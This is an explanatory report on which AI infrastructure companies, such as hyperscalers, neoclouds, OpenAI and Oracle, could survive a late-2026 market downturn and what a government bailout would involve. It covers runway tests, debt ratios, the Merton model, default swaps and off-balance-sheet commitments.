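# Which AI companies would survive a market crash, and which might need a government rescue

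## The companies, the money at risk and what counts as a bailout

The AI infrastructure buildout is the construction of data centers, with their chips and electricity supply, to train and run AI models. The companies paying for it differ widely in financial strength. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have large profits from older businesses. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, buys them largely with borrowed money. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rivals plan to use far more computing power than their current profits could pay for. A steep fall in AI share prices in the autumn of 2026 made it more important to ask which of these companies could survive a bust on their own, and whether the US government would or should rescue any of the others.

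A bailout is government money, guarantees or purchases that go to a company or its lenders to prevent a failure. The definition includes lenders because they supply much of the money now going into data centers.

### Who pays whom

The chain starts with the chip makers, above all Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue passed $100 billion for the first time in November 2026. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), puts computing equipment at about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus. Most of the money spent on a data center therefore passes quickly to Nvidia, competitors such as AMD and Broadcom, and their suppliers.

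The main buyers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centers. They pay for chips and sites, and try to earn the money back by renting out computing power or using it in their own products. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are newer companies that also rent out AI chips, but they have no older business to support them. Their customers are often hyperscalers. Microsoft alone supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, by the finance professor Schmedders (2026).

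Data center developers construct the building, arrange the power and lease the site to a cloud company. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe develops the site, Oracle runs the cloud service and OpenAI uses the computing power. OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays Crusoe, and Crusoe pays whoever financed the construction. Such plans can shrink before any company fails. The partners had meant to add nearly a gigawatt to the 1.2 gigawatts first planned at Abilene, but Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reported that operational and financial problems had ended the expansion even though the financing was in place.

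Model developers, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, are at the end of the supply chain. Their customers' fees, together with the hyperscalers' own AI sales, must eventually pay for the rest of the chain. For now the developers also spend investors' money, and some of their largest investors are their own suppliers. In the Vanderbilt University policy paper *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) calls this circular financing. A chip maker or cloud company buys shares in a model developer, which uses the cash to buy chips or computing power from its new shareholder. Some of the supplier's sales then depend on its own willingness to keep investing, which is likely to weaken in a bad market.

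Banks, bond buyers and private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers, finance all of these companies. The lenders often lend to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that owns one project and owes its debt, and the tenant's rent repays them. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that the model developers in effect use the hyperscalers' good credit. A lender that would hesitate over a long-term commitment from OpenAI may accept one from a hyperscaler that rents the building and provides it to OpenAI. This arrangement raises more money, but it leaves the hyperscaler owing rent on a building whose real user may stop paying.

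### How much money is at stake

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined capital spending of the five hyperscalers at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and projects over $800 billion for 2026. The 2026 total would, for the first time, exceed their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) reports the projected shortfall. Forecasts have risen since March, when Ramzanali put the same five companies' 2026 spending at about $700 billion.

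Companies this profitable can spend more than they take in without being in distress, because they hold cash, can borrow, and can order less next year. But the buildout needs outside money to continue at its present pace. Fortune's *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $3 trillion in AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, about half of which would have to come from outside financing. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. The outlook includes a projection that hyperscaler earnings before interest, tax and depreciation will grow 30 percent a year through 2029. Brill runs investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, whose portfolios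 may hold this debt.

Each of these figures omits some of what the companies have promised to pay, because reported debt excludes many leases and purchase contracts. The Federal Reserve has had to count those separately.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion and that US projects would cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, or roughly 3.6 percent of gross domestic product a year. By that estimate, the buildout would be larger, relative to the economy, than the American canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Ramzanali, who looks only at 2026, is less sure that it would exceed the railroad boom, because published estimates of that boom's peak disagree. The $10.3 trillion figure assumes that companies complete a long list of projects, which they may not do, as Abilene shows.

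The whole market depends on customers eventually paying enough to cover these costs, and it is unclear whether they will. In October, the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue through 2030 but can expect at most $3.6 trillion from AI, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

Several assumptions produce that gap. Gartner assumes that companies carry out the spending they have announced, pay their financing costs and earn a 12 percent return on invested capital. Gibson (2026) reported in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that Gartner also predicts less than half of AI revenue will reach companies that own much infrastructure, because most sellers of AI products rent their computing power. An owner that earned 8 percent would miss Gartner's 12 percent bar but could still repay its lenders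 in full, so the $4.9 trillion is a shortfall against what investors hope for, not a forecast of defaults. The end date probably also widens the gap, since a data center that opens in 2030 adds its cost to the total but almost none of its revenue.

Even so, the return does not account for most of the gap. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, cites Gartner's forecast of $7.5 trillion in AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030, more than twice the expected revenue even before allowing for any profit. The revenue side is less certain. Ramzanali cites J.P. Morgan analysts who think $650 billion a year would justify $5 trillion of investment, and Bain consultants who think the industry needs $2 trillion a year. Because careful estimates of the revenue needed differ threefold, any exact figure for the gap is unreliable.

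Gartner expects some companies to suffer more than others. Hyperscalers could plausibly cover AI losses with other income for years, but Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will cease to operate independently by 2030, which could include takeovers as well as bankruptcies.

### The market in late 2026

Suppliers' shares fell early as investor sentiment worsened. Between June and mid-November, manufacturing, utility and mining companies linked to data centers lost $4.2 trillion in stock market value, according to EconoTimes' *Data-Center-Linked Stocks Lose $4.2 Trillion in Market Value Since June* (2026). This erased nearly half of the $9.4 trillion they had gained over the preceding 12 months. Corning, which makes fiber-optic products, and Comfort Systems USA, which installs cooling equipment, both fell about 50 percent from their peaks.

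The wider market turned later. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, set a record on October 6. On November 5, two days after midterm elections that Democrats won, investors sold AI shares heavily for fear that new limits on data centers would stall construction. CoreWeave and Nebius had by then lost half or more of their value in a month, as Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported. A week later Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, and by November 20 the S&P 500 had shed about $8 trillion, or more than 11 percent. (The $8 trillion and the suppliers' $4.2 trillion cover overlapping companies and different months, so they cannot be added together.)

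Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. Its shares jumped 33 percent that day and the S&P 500 rose about 5 percent, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* that the rally recovered only about $3 trillion of the $8 trillion lost. The recovery continued into December, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) put the index at 7,404 on December 1.

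OpenAI ended November with sales running at about $50 billion a year, far above the $13 billion it took in during 2025 but roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target. Worries about its revenue deepened a sell-off in AI stocks on December 4, when the S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent to 7,297, Nvidia lost nearly 8 percent and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The decline was narrow, with more stocks in the index up than down an hour before the close, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

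### Three events that people call a crash

A "crash" can mean a fall in share prices, a cut in AI spending or a closure of credit markets, and these hurt different companies. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, similarly distinguishes the effects of share prices on household wealth, the effects of AI spending on the economy, and the further damage that fragile financing could cause.

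A fall in share prices makes a company's owners poorer but doesn't reduce the company's cash. A hyperscaler with steady profits can ignore the fall for a long time. It is a more immediate problem for a model developer that pays its bills by selling new shares, or for a neocloud that hoped to raise money the same way.

When a hyperscaler cuts AI spending by cancelling orders, it keeps more of its cash, but chip makers, builders and neoclouds lose revenue they had counted on. The strongest companies in the chain can therefore protect themselves with spending cuts that would ruin the weakest.

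When credit markets close, lenders refuse new loans or charge more than any borrower can pay. This is most dangerous for companies with unfinished projects or debts about to fall due, even if all their customers are paying on time.

By early December 2026 share prices had clearly fallen, but there had apparently been no general cut in spending, since forecasts still showed growth. Brill reported that investment-grade companies were paying a spread, the extra interest over government bonds, of less than 0.8 of a percentage point, which does not suggest panic. Conditions were far worse for weaker borrowers. The junk bond market had closed, and the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default had hit a record in November. Interest rates were adding to the strain. The ten-year Treasury yield stood at 5.02 percent on December 4, and traders saw a roughly 95 percent chance that the Federal Reserve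 would raise rates the following week.

Schmedders argues that if a few large customers cut their spending plans, investors could mark down many apparently separate deals at once, and lenders might then pull back, even without a large default. Ramzanali contrasts a bust that stays mostly inside the technology industry, as in 2000, with one that damages lenders and spreads through the economy, as in 2008. The case for a rescue is much stronger in the second kind of bust.

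### Illiquid or insolvent

A company is illiquid when it cannot pay its bills on time, whatever its assets are worth. It is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth, even if it can still pay its bills.

Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana illustrates the difference between illiquidity and insolvency. An SPV named Beignet borrowed roughly $27 billion for it, about 90 percent of the project's value, and Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the project will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 due to lenders. Without Meta's promises to support the debt, a drop of more than about 11 percent in incoming cash would cause the project to miss payments and become illiquid, even if the buildings kept their value. The project would be insolvent if its value fell by more than 10 percent, but lenders might not notice for years if the rent kept arriving.

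Whether a company is illiquid or insolvent determines who bears the loss in a rescue. A government that lends to an illiquid but solvent company can expect its money back once the cash shortage passes. An insolvent company owes more than its assets are worth, so a new loan mostly repays earlier lenders and shifts their losses to the public. Officials rarely know which case they face, because that depends on what the assets would sell for. Used AI chips and half-built data centers are worth least when many owners are selling at once, so a company that is only short of cash at first may be insolvent within a week.

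### Forms of rescue, and bankruptcy

Governments can move markets without bailing anyone out. President Trump said he "convinced" Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, which helped to lift share prices by trillions of dollars at no public expense. South Korea prepared a stabilization fund as its AI shares fell (Lee, 2026, *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans*). Such a fund supports a whole market rather than saving a particular company from failure. A bailout in the stricter sense can take several forms. In 2008 the US government used loans, guarantees and purchases of securities, through more than 20 programs that Congress created and through actions by the Federal Reserve.

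**Loan.** The government lends when private lenders will not, usually against collateral. This suits a solvent company that is short of cash, but it adds to the debts of an insolvent one.

**Guarantee.** Private lenders supply the cash, and the government promises to repay them if the company does not. A guarantee is one kind of backstop, which is a promise by a stronger party to pay if a weaker one fails to. The government pays nothing when it makes the promise but may have to pay a great deal later. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, set off a dispute by floating a guarantee for AI infrastructure (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*).

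In a **share purchase**, the government puts in money that the company need not repay and becomes a part owner. The new capital can make an insolvent company solvent again. It also dilutes existing shareholders' stakes and gives taxpayers a share of any recovery.

In a **purchase commitment**, the government agrees to buy the company's computing power so that lenders can count on the revenue. Nvidia has made a similar private commitment to CoreWeave, agreeing to buy its unsold capacity until 2032. A government commitment is hard to tell from ordinary procurement, in which an agency buys computing power it needs at the market price. It is a rescue if the agency buys to keep the company in business.

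**Tax relief** lets a company keep money it would otherwise owe the government. It does little for a loss-making company that has no income tax to pay, unless it comes as a cash refund. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that US tax law already subsidizes borrowing for AI data centers. A standing rule like this is not a bailout, because its purpose is not to prevent a particular failure.

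**Bankruptcy** follows if a company gets none of this help and private investors also decline to step in. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, the company keeps operating while a court oversees a plan to cut its debts or exchange them for shares. Shareholders usually lose most or all of their investment, and lenders may end up owning the business. The new owners would have good reason to keep operating the data centers if they can earn more than they cost to run.

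## How to test whether a company would survive

A company survives a bust if its money lasts until customers and lenders come back. An outsider can estimate this roughly from published accounts by choosing a shock, estimating the cash that would still come in, adding up the unavoidable payments and the debts that fall due, and working out how long the money would last. This tests for illiquidity. The company is also insolvent if its assets are worth less than its debts, and the Merton model estimates the value of those assets from share prices.

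### Building the test

The shock has to be specific enough to change numbers in the accounts. For example, the largest customer stops paying, rents on renewed contracts fall by a third, and nobody lends for two years. "AI demand disappoints" is too vague. Rating agencies publish useful scenarios. When S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle's credit rating in July 2026, it warned that demand for computing power could reverse if the leading model developers could no longer raise money or stopped subsidizing their customers, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes a less dramatic shock in which a building is finished late, the tenant gains the right to cancel its lease, and the rent never starts.

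The length of the shock matters as much as its depth. S&P expects Oracle to spend more than it takes in until about 2029, so it would be strained far less if credit markets closed for three months than if they closed for two years.

Operating cash flow usually falls faster than revenue, because a data center's rent and staff cost the same when half the chips are idle. A company with revenue of 100 and running costs of 60 has a cash flow of 40. If revenue drops 20 percent and costs don't change, cash flow halves. A test should also account for the loss of customer prepayments. S&P's forecast that Oracle will run nearly $42 billion short in fiscal 2027 already includes money that customers pay in advance, so the shortfall would grow if customers stopped signing contracts.

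The next step is to list the payments the company must make to avoid default. These include rent on signed leases, construction bills for sites too far along to abandon, and payments under take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The list excludes spending the company could still cancel.

*AI Credit* (2026), a report from the rating agency KBRA, counts about $3.2 trillion of commitments at seven large AI companies, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024. That total combines debt-like obligations, capacity orders, and guarantees that may never cost anything. KBRA recommends analyzing each kind separately, considering when it falls due and whether the company can cancel it.

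It is also easy to count a payment twice. Under US accounting rules, operating cash flow is already net of interest and most rent, so the list of payments should leave those out. The list should include rent on leases that have not yet started, since past cash flow does not reflect it. It should also include loan principal due during the shock, because the test assumes that nobody will refinance it.

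The company can meet these payments from its cash and from any credit lines that banks have committed to and it has not yet drawn. In May 2025 Oracle had $11.2 billion in cash and marketable securities and an undrawn $6 billion credit line, according to Investing.com's *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). The line was due to expire in 2027, so it would not have helped in a later shock. Banks can also refuse to lend under a credit line if the company has broken its conditions.

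Even cash in the bank may be unavailable when a company needs it. Interviewed for PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026), Advait Arun of the think tank Center for Public Enterprise doubted that CoreWeave would have cash "in the right account" if a lender suddenly demanded more collateral. CoreWeave's lenders let it hold as little as $100 million.

Runway, the time a company can keep paying its bills without raising new money, is then:

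**runway in months = 12 × (cash + committed undrawn credit) ÷ (yearly unavoidable payments − yearly operating cash flow under the shock)**

If the denominator is zero or negative, the company takes in at least as much as it must pay and does not run out.

### Three invented companies

Company A is a cloud company with a large and profitable older business. Company B borrows to buy chips and rents them out. Company C develops AI models, loses money and has promised to buy a lot of computing power. All amounts are in billions of dollars, and the yearly figures already include the effects of the shock.

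| Company | Cash and undrawn credit | Operating cash flow | Unavoidable payments | Yearly shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | any amount | 140 | 85 | none | does not run out |
| B | 6 | 5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | about 13 months |
| C | 40 | −25 | 30 | 55 | about 9 months |
| C, if suppliers accept less | 40 | −25 | 10 | 35 | about 14 months |

Company A has a surplus of 55, so its cash flow would have to fall another 39 percent before it had to draw on its savings. If A had planned to spend 180 this year, its free cash flow would have looked alarming before the shock, but it can cancel any spending above 85.

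B collects more from customers than it spends on running the business, but it will still fail unless someone refinances its debt within about a year. A temporary loan makes the most sense for B, provided its chips are worth more than it owes.

C has nearly seven times as much cash and credit as B but runs out sooner. Whether it survives depends heavily on its suppliers, who may prefer receiving 10 from a customer that stays in business to claiming 30 in bankruptcy court. To last 24 months, C would need to raise 70 if it pays its suppliers in full, or 30 if they accept the cut. If a government lent C the full 70, the extra 40 would in effect go to the suppliers.

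The formula spreads payments evenly over the year, but real debt payments are less even. Suppose that 7 of B's 10.5 is a single loan due at the end of the third month. By then B has its original 6, plus 1.25 from operations, minus about 0.9 in other payments. That leaves under 6.4 to repay 7, so B defaults in month three instead of month thirteen. Anyone using the formula on a real company should therefore redo the calculation month by month once they know the loan dates.

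### The ratios lenders watch

Lenders seldom publish a runway. They quote ratios, each of which captures part of the test.

The debt service coverage ratio is the cash available to pay lenders in a period, divided by the interest and principal due in that period. At a ratio of r, cash can fall by a fraction of 1 − 1/r before it no longer covers the payments. That is a third at a ratio of 1.5, but only about 11% at the 1.12 of Meta's Hyperion project. The ratio leaves out savings, and it can look safe until the final year when a loan has small regular payments and a large final one.

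Debt to earnings compares what a company owes with its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). Analysts disagree about how to measure both debt and EBITDA. For May 2026, *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* (Ranganathan, 2026) gives a ratio of 4.3 from Oracle's reported figures and 3.6 by an S&P analyst's estimate. The ratios of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all below 1, so Oracle's is the highest of the five by either measure. But the choice of measure can affect whether Oracle is downgraded. Fitch, another rating agency, set its downgrade threshold for Oracle at 3.5, or 4 with rents included, while S&P's is 4.5 on its own definition.

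Leases make the ratio even harder to interpret. Moody's adds a lease to a company's adjusted debt once the lease begins, according to *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Oracle had signed roughly $260 billion of data center leases, some of which don't start until 2027. Adding all of them to its $129.5 billion of reported debt would triple the ratio to about 13. That is too harsh, because the buildings aren't earning anything yet, but excluding the leases omits rent that Oracle has already promised to pay. EBITDA also excludes depreciation, so a company whose chips need replacing after five years can have the same ratio as one whose pipelines last forty.

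A maturity schedule lists how much debt comes due each year. Large sums due in a single year are dangerous if credit markets close that year, as some telecom companies found in 2001–02. Arun told PREA Quarterly that this danger had lessened for the biggest data centers. Developers used to take a short loan for the first years and replace it with a longer one. In at least one newer deal, a single loan covers construction and the whole life of the building, and the hyperscaler has agreed to start paying rent even if the power connection is late.

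A repayment schedule shows when a company's debt comes due, but not how much interest the company will pay on the debt that replaces it. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47 percent on December 4. At that rate, refinancing $10 billion of debt that now pays 4 percent would add almost $450 million a year in interest.

Customer concentration is the share of current or contracted future revenue that comes from a company's largest customers. CoreWeave relies mainly on Microsoft, and OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracts. A Reuters story carried by the Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that Moody's analysts warned about Oracle's reliance on a single customer and called its construction program effectively one of the world's largest project financings, perhaps the largest. The customer's finances matter as well as the percentage, since 70 percent from Microsoft is safer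 than 50 percent from a company that is losing money. The percentage can also understate the risk. If a landlord's tenants are three cloud companies that all use the space to serve OpenAI, the landlord has something close to one customer in economic terms.

The last common measure compares how long a debt runs with how long the contract meant to repay it runs. Oracle's data center leases run for 15 to 19 years, while its deals with customers run for up to five. So for at least ten years of each lease, no current customer has agreed to cover the rent. The S&P analyst Andrew Chang called this an "absolutely key risk". The chips also have a limited life, which Cleary Gottlieb put at around seven years on average, though it noted that some people think it could be as short as three.

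The gap in years doesn't measure the price the next customer will pay, which could be higher if computing power stays scarce. Reported contract lengths can also be wrong. Early reports described SpaceX's agreement to rent computing power to Anthropic as a multi-year commitment, but according to PPC Land it was a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice.

### The Merton model

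The runway test leaves out what a company's assets would sell for. Merton's *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974) provides the standard way to include that value. The model treats a company as a pool of assets financed by shares and one debt. If the assets are worth more than the debt when it falls due, the owners repay it and keep the rest. Otherwise, they hand the company to its lenders and lose only their shares. Owning the shares is therefore like holding a call option, a right to buy the assets for the amount of the debt.

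Distance to default measures how many typical swings in asset value separate the company from the point at which walking away makes sense. In the form given by Jessen and Lando (2015), in *Robustness of Distance-to-Default*, with D for the debt, it is:

**DD = [ln(V ÷ D) + (μ − σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)**

V is the market value of the assets, μ their expected yearly growth, σ their volatility (the size of their usual yearly swings) and T the number of years until the debt is due. The σ²/2 term accounts for volatility making a value compound more slowly than its average return suggests. The probability of default is N(−DD), where N is the cumulative normal distribution.

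For example, a company with assets of 200, debt of 100 due in one year, expected growth of 5 percent and volatility of 25 percent has a distance to default of about 2.8 and a probability of default of about 0.2 percent. If investors decide that the assets are worth only 150, the distance drops to 1.7 and the probability rises to 4.5 percent. Volatility usually rises after such a fall, and if it reaches 35 percent, the distance drops to 1.1 and the probability rises to 13 percent. The probability rises even though the company has the same debt and cash and has paid every bill on time.

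Falling share prices have this effect because the model estimates the market value of a company's assets mainly from them. Nobody can observe that value, so analysts guess the assets' volatility and use an option-pricing formula to find the asset value that would explain each day's share price. They then calculate the volatility of those values and repeat the process with the new figure until it stops changing.

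Defining debt also takes some judgment. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Default Risk Among Australian Listed Corporations* (2015) counts all liabilities due within a year plus half of the rest. By that measure, the median Australian company's distance to default fell to about 2.5 in the 2008 crisis, as share prices dropped and volatility rose.

The model ranks companies by risk better than it estimates how likely each is to default. In the Australian data, companies that failed had an average predicted default probability of about 12 percent over the preceding year, compared with 1.5 percent for the others. Given one company that failed and one that survived, the model would rate the failed one as riskier 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, which is useful but still leaves many mistakes. *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model* (Bharath and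 Shumway, 2008) found that a statistical model with additional variables predicted defaults better than Merton's probabilities did.

To find out why such a simplified model ranks companies so well, Jessen and Lando simulated companies that broke its assumptions and checked whether the ranking held. Changing the rule for when a company defaults had little effect. Large, sudden jumps in asset value made the ranking less accurate, and so did volatility that changes over time, because volatility estimated in a calm period makes a company look safer than it is. AI companies seem exposed to both problems. Losing one large customer could wipe out much of a neocloud's value in a day, and share prices in early 2026 would have been a poor guide to the volatility of November. The model's default probabilities also tend to be far too low for relatively safe companies, so commercial versions use historical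 default records instead of the normal distribution.

Allianz Investment Management ran three models of this family on eight large US technology companies in *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* (2026). A severe shock to share prices, volatility and debt cut the distance to default by two standard deviations but added only about 0.2 of a percentage point to the interest that lenders should demand. The increase was small because a company far from default can move much closer to it with little added risk. Under a normal distribution, a fall in distance from 6 to 4 leaves the chance of default below 0.01 percent, while a fall from 3 to 1 raises it from 0.1 percent to 16 percent.

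The model also explains why shareholders and lenders can react differently to the same spending plan. Karoui (2026), in *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?*, notes that an option gains value when the outcome becomes more uncertain. A company that borrows for a risky AI project may make its shareholders better off, because they keep the gains and can walk away from the losses. Its lenders bear more risk for the same interest. A rise in the share price after a big investment announcement is therefore weak evidence that the company has become a safer borrower. Karoui works for PIMCO, the largest investor in the Hyperion bonds, and sees the question from the lenders' side.

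### Credit ratings and default swaps

A credit rating adds the judgment of analysts who forecast a company's spending and adjust its accounts for leases and other commitments. Rating agencies also publish what would lead them to change a rating. S&P has said it could downgrade Oracle again if it expects debt to stay above 4.5 times earnings, no longer believes free cash flow will turn positive by fiscal 2029, or takes a negative view of the AI industry as a whole. The interest rate on a $10 billion Oracle credit line depends on the company's rating, so a downgrade would raise its interest costs when it has the least cash to spare.

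Credit agencies change ratings slowly. S&P and Moody's warned about Oracle in July 2025 by lowering their outlooks to negative, but S&P waited a year to cut its rating to BBB−, the lowest grade above junk. It then admitted it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required". S&P had expected capital spending of $60 billion in fiscal 2027, but Oracle's own guidance was $90 billion to $95 billion.

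Traders reacted before the downgrade. A credit default swap is insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Zhao's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* (2026) reported that the premium on Oracle's debt had already reached 1.98 percent a year on March 27, more than three months before the downgrade. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* (2026) reported that the premium was at a record 3.85 percent by December 4, while S&P's rating was still BBB−.

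Dividing the premium by the share of their money that lenders would lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default. If lenders lost 60 percent, a common assumption, Oracle's premium would imply a chance of about 6.4 percent a year, or 27 percent over five years. That forecast is almost certainly too high, because sellers charge extra for bearing risk and many buyers are not worried about Oracle in particular. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that trading in Oracle swaps rose from a little over $200 million in a seven-week period of 2024 to about $5 billion in the comparable period of 2025, although few people expected a default soon. Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) reported that traders had made the swaps their preferred way to hedge or bet against the whole AI boom.

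So a jump in the premium may reflect fear about AI in general. The investment strategist Lisa Shalett wanted to use it as a gauge of that fear, telling Fortune (2026) that worry about Oracle's ability to pay would be an early sign of wider nervousness.

Percentage changes in swap prices can also sound worse than they are. *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) disputed a widely shared August post that described "carnage" in hyperscaler bonds. The average premium for Allianz's eight companies had more than doubled in a year, but only from about 0.22 to 0.50 percent.

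Allianz reads the same numbers the opposite way. When its models count leases and other commitments outside reported debt, their estimate of the fair premium rises sixfold over that year, which suggests that swap traders saw the risk rising but underestimated by how much. The models treat those commitments as debt without crediting the revenue they may bring, so the sixfold rise is better read as an upper estimate. Still, traders can price only what they know about, and much of the debt behind AI data centers belongs to SPVs that have no traded shares or default swaps. To assess those, an outsider has to rely on the coverage ratio, the tenant's finances and the terms of the lease.

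## Leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that are not counted as debt

Reported debt is mostly money that a company has borrowed and not yet repaid. AI companies have also signed leases on unfinished data centers, ordered chips and electricity years ahead, and guaranteed the value of buildings that other companies own. US accounting rules keep most of these payments off the balance sheet until a building opens, a supplier delivers or a loss becomes likely. At seven of the largest companies, these commitments total more than $3 trillion, compared with about $800 billion of recorded debt.

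### When a promise becomes a liability

A company that signs a 15-year lease on a data center still under construction records no liability until the landlord hands over the building. It then records the promised rent, discounted to its value at that date. Even then, the balance sheet usually lists the lease separately from bonds and loans. Rent tends to start at about the time of the handover. Before then, the tenant is already committed to paying rent from an approximate date, and it can escape only if the contract allows, for example because the building is very late.

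The length of the lease also affects how much the tenant records, because a tenant counts an option to renew only if it is "reasonably certain" to use it. Initial data center leases used to run 10 to 15 years, but IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reported that some now run only four, because tenants fear that chips will become obsolete and are unsure that AI will be profitable. A tenant with a four-year lease and options for 16 more years records four years of rent. If the rent is level and the discount rate is 6.58 percent, the interest rate on the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus, those four years account for only 31 percent of the present value of 20 years of rent.

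The buyer in a take-or-pay contract records a liability only as deliveries or payment dates arrive. Until then, it lists the undelivered part of the order in the notes to its accounts, because accountants treat that part as an exchange that neither side has carried out. A company that orders goods to resell, as chip makers do, may have to record a loss sooner if the market price falls far enough below the price it agreed to pay.

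Under a residual value guarantee, the tenant pays only if it leaves and the building then sells for less than an agreed minimum. The tenant records the guarantee when a payment is "probable". Companies outside AI also give these guarantees. Hudson Labs found that the drinks company Keurig Dr Pepper had 16 leases with separate entities, each with a residual value guarantee, and had judged that it would probably owe nothing on them.

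A company may not have to record either a lease renewal or a guarantee on the same building, even when it will probably owe money under one of them. Suppose a tenant is 60 percent likely to renew its lease, and if it leaves, there is an even chance that the building sells below the guaranteed floor price. Renewal isn't "reasonably certain", and a guarantee payment, at 20 percent, isn't "probable", so the tenant records neither, although it is 80 percent likely to owe a large sum under one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum" in the lecture *Data Centers* (2026) and claims that one of the two obligations is certain to come due. That goes slightly too far, since the tenant owes nothing more if it leaves and the building sells above the floor.

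Under another rule, a company must put an SPV's entire debt on its own balance sheet if it is the SPV's "primary beneficiary", which roughly means that it controls the activities that matter most to the SPV's results and stands to take a significant share of the losses or gains. Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated* (2026) reported that Meta decided it was not the primary beneficiary of the Hyperion venture. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the decision but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for the hardest judgments in an audit, and called the question "especially challenging".

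Meta manages the construction, will run the property, is the only tenant and guarantees the campus's value, all of which favor consolidating the venture into Meta's accounts. But outside investors own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta has the right to leave. According to IFR, S&P thought the site's importance to Meta would normally be a reason to consolidate it, but that Meta's options to leave were reason enough not to.

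### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

The Federal Reserve first examined these commitments closely in its Financial Stability Report of November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* that the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The count covers the five hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) and the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the same companies' recorded debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

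The Fed warned that the $3 trillion is undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. For example, rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to the Fed's total, but at 6 percent interest those payments are worth only about $9.7 billion on the day the lease starts. Also, unlike a bond repayment, each year's rent buys the company another year's use of a data center, which may or may not earn back the cost.

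Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' own filings and reached $3.18 trillion:

| Type of commitment | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | $1.14 trillion | 36% |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion | about 4% |

These mid-2026 figures predate a guarantee of up to $105 billion that Nvidia signed in August. Including it would raise the last share to about 7 percent.

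The breakdown shows that nearly all of the $3 trillion the Fed counted is the seven technology companies' own rent and orders, rather than promises to cover weaker companies' debts. These commitments are a harder test of survival than guarantees, because a company must pay them whether or not another company fails. Microsoft, for example, has $329 billion of leases that have not yet commenced. Losses can also spread without guarantees, because developers and suppliers borrow against these leases and orders, which leaves their lenders dependent on the same few companies.

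Some of the $3 trillion has little to do with AI, and some may be counted twice. Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase contracts covers content as well as energy and supplies. If a cloud company orders chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders the parts for them, the total could include both orders even though the first payment would fund the second. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Meta's rent at Hyperion and its guarantee of the same buildings both count. The Fed hasn't published exactly what it included, so outsiders can't correct for this precisely.

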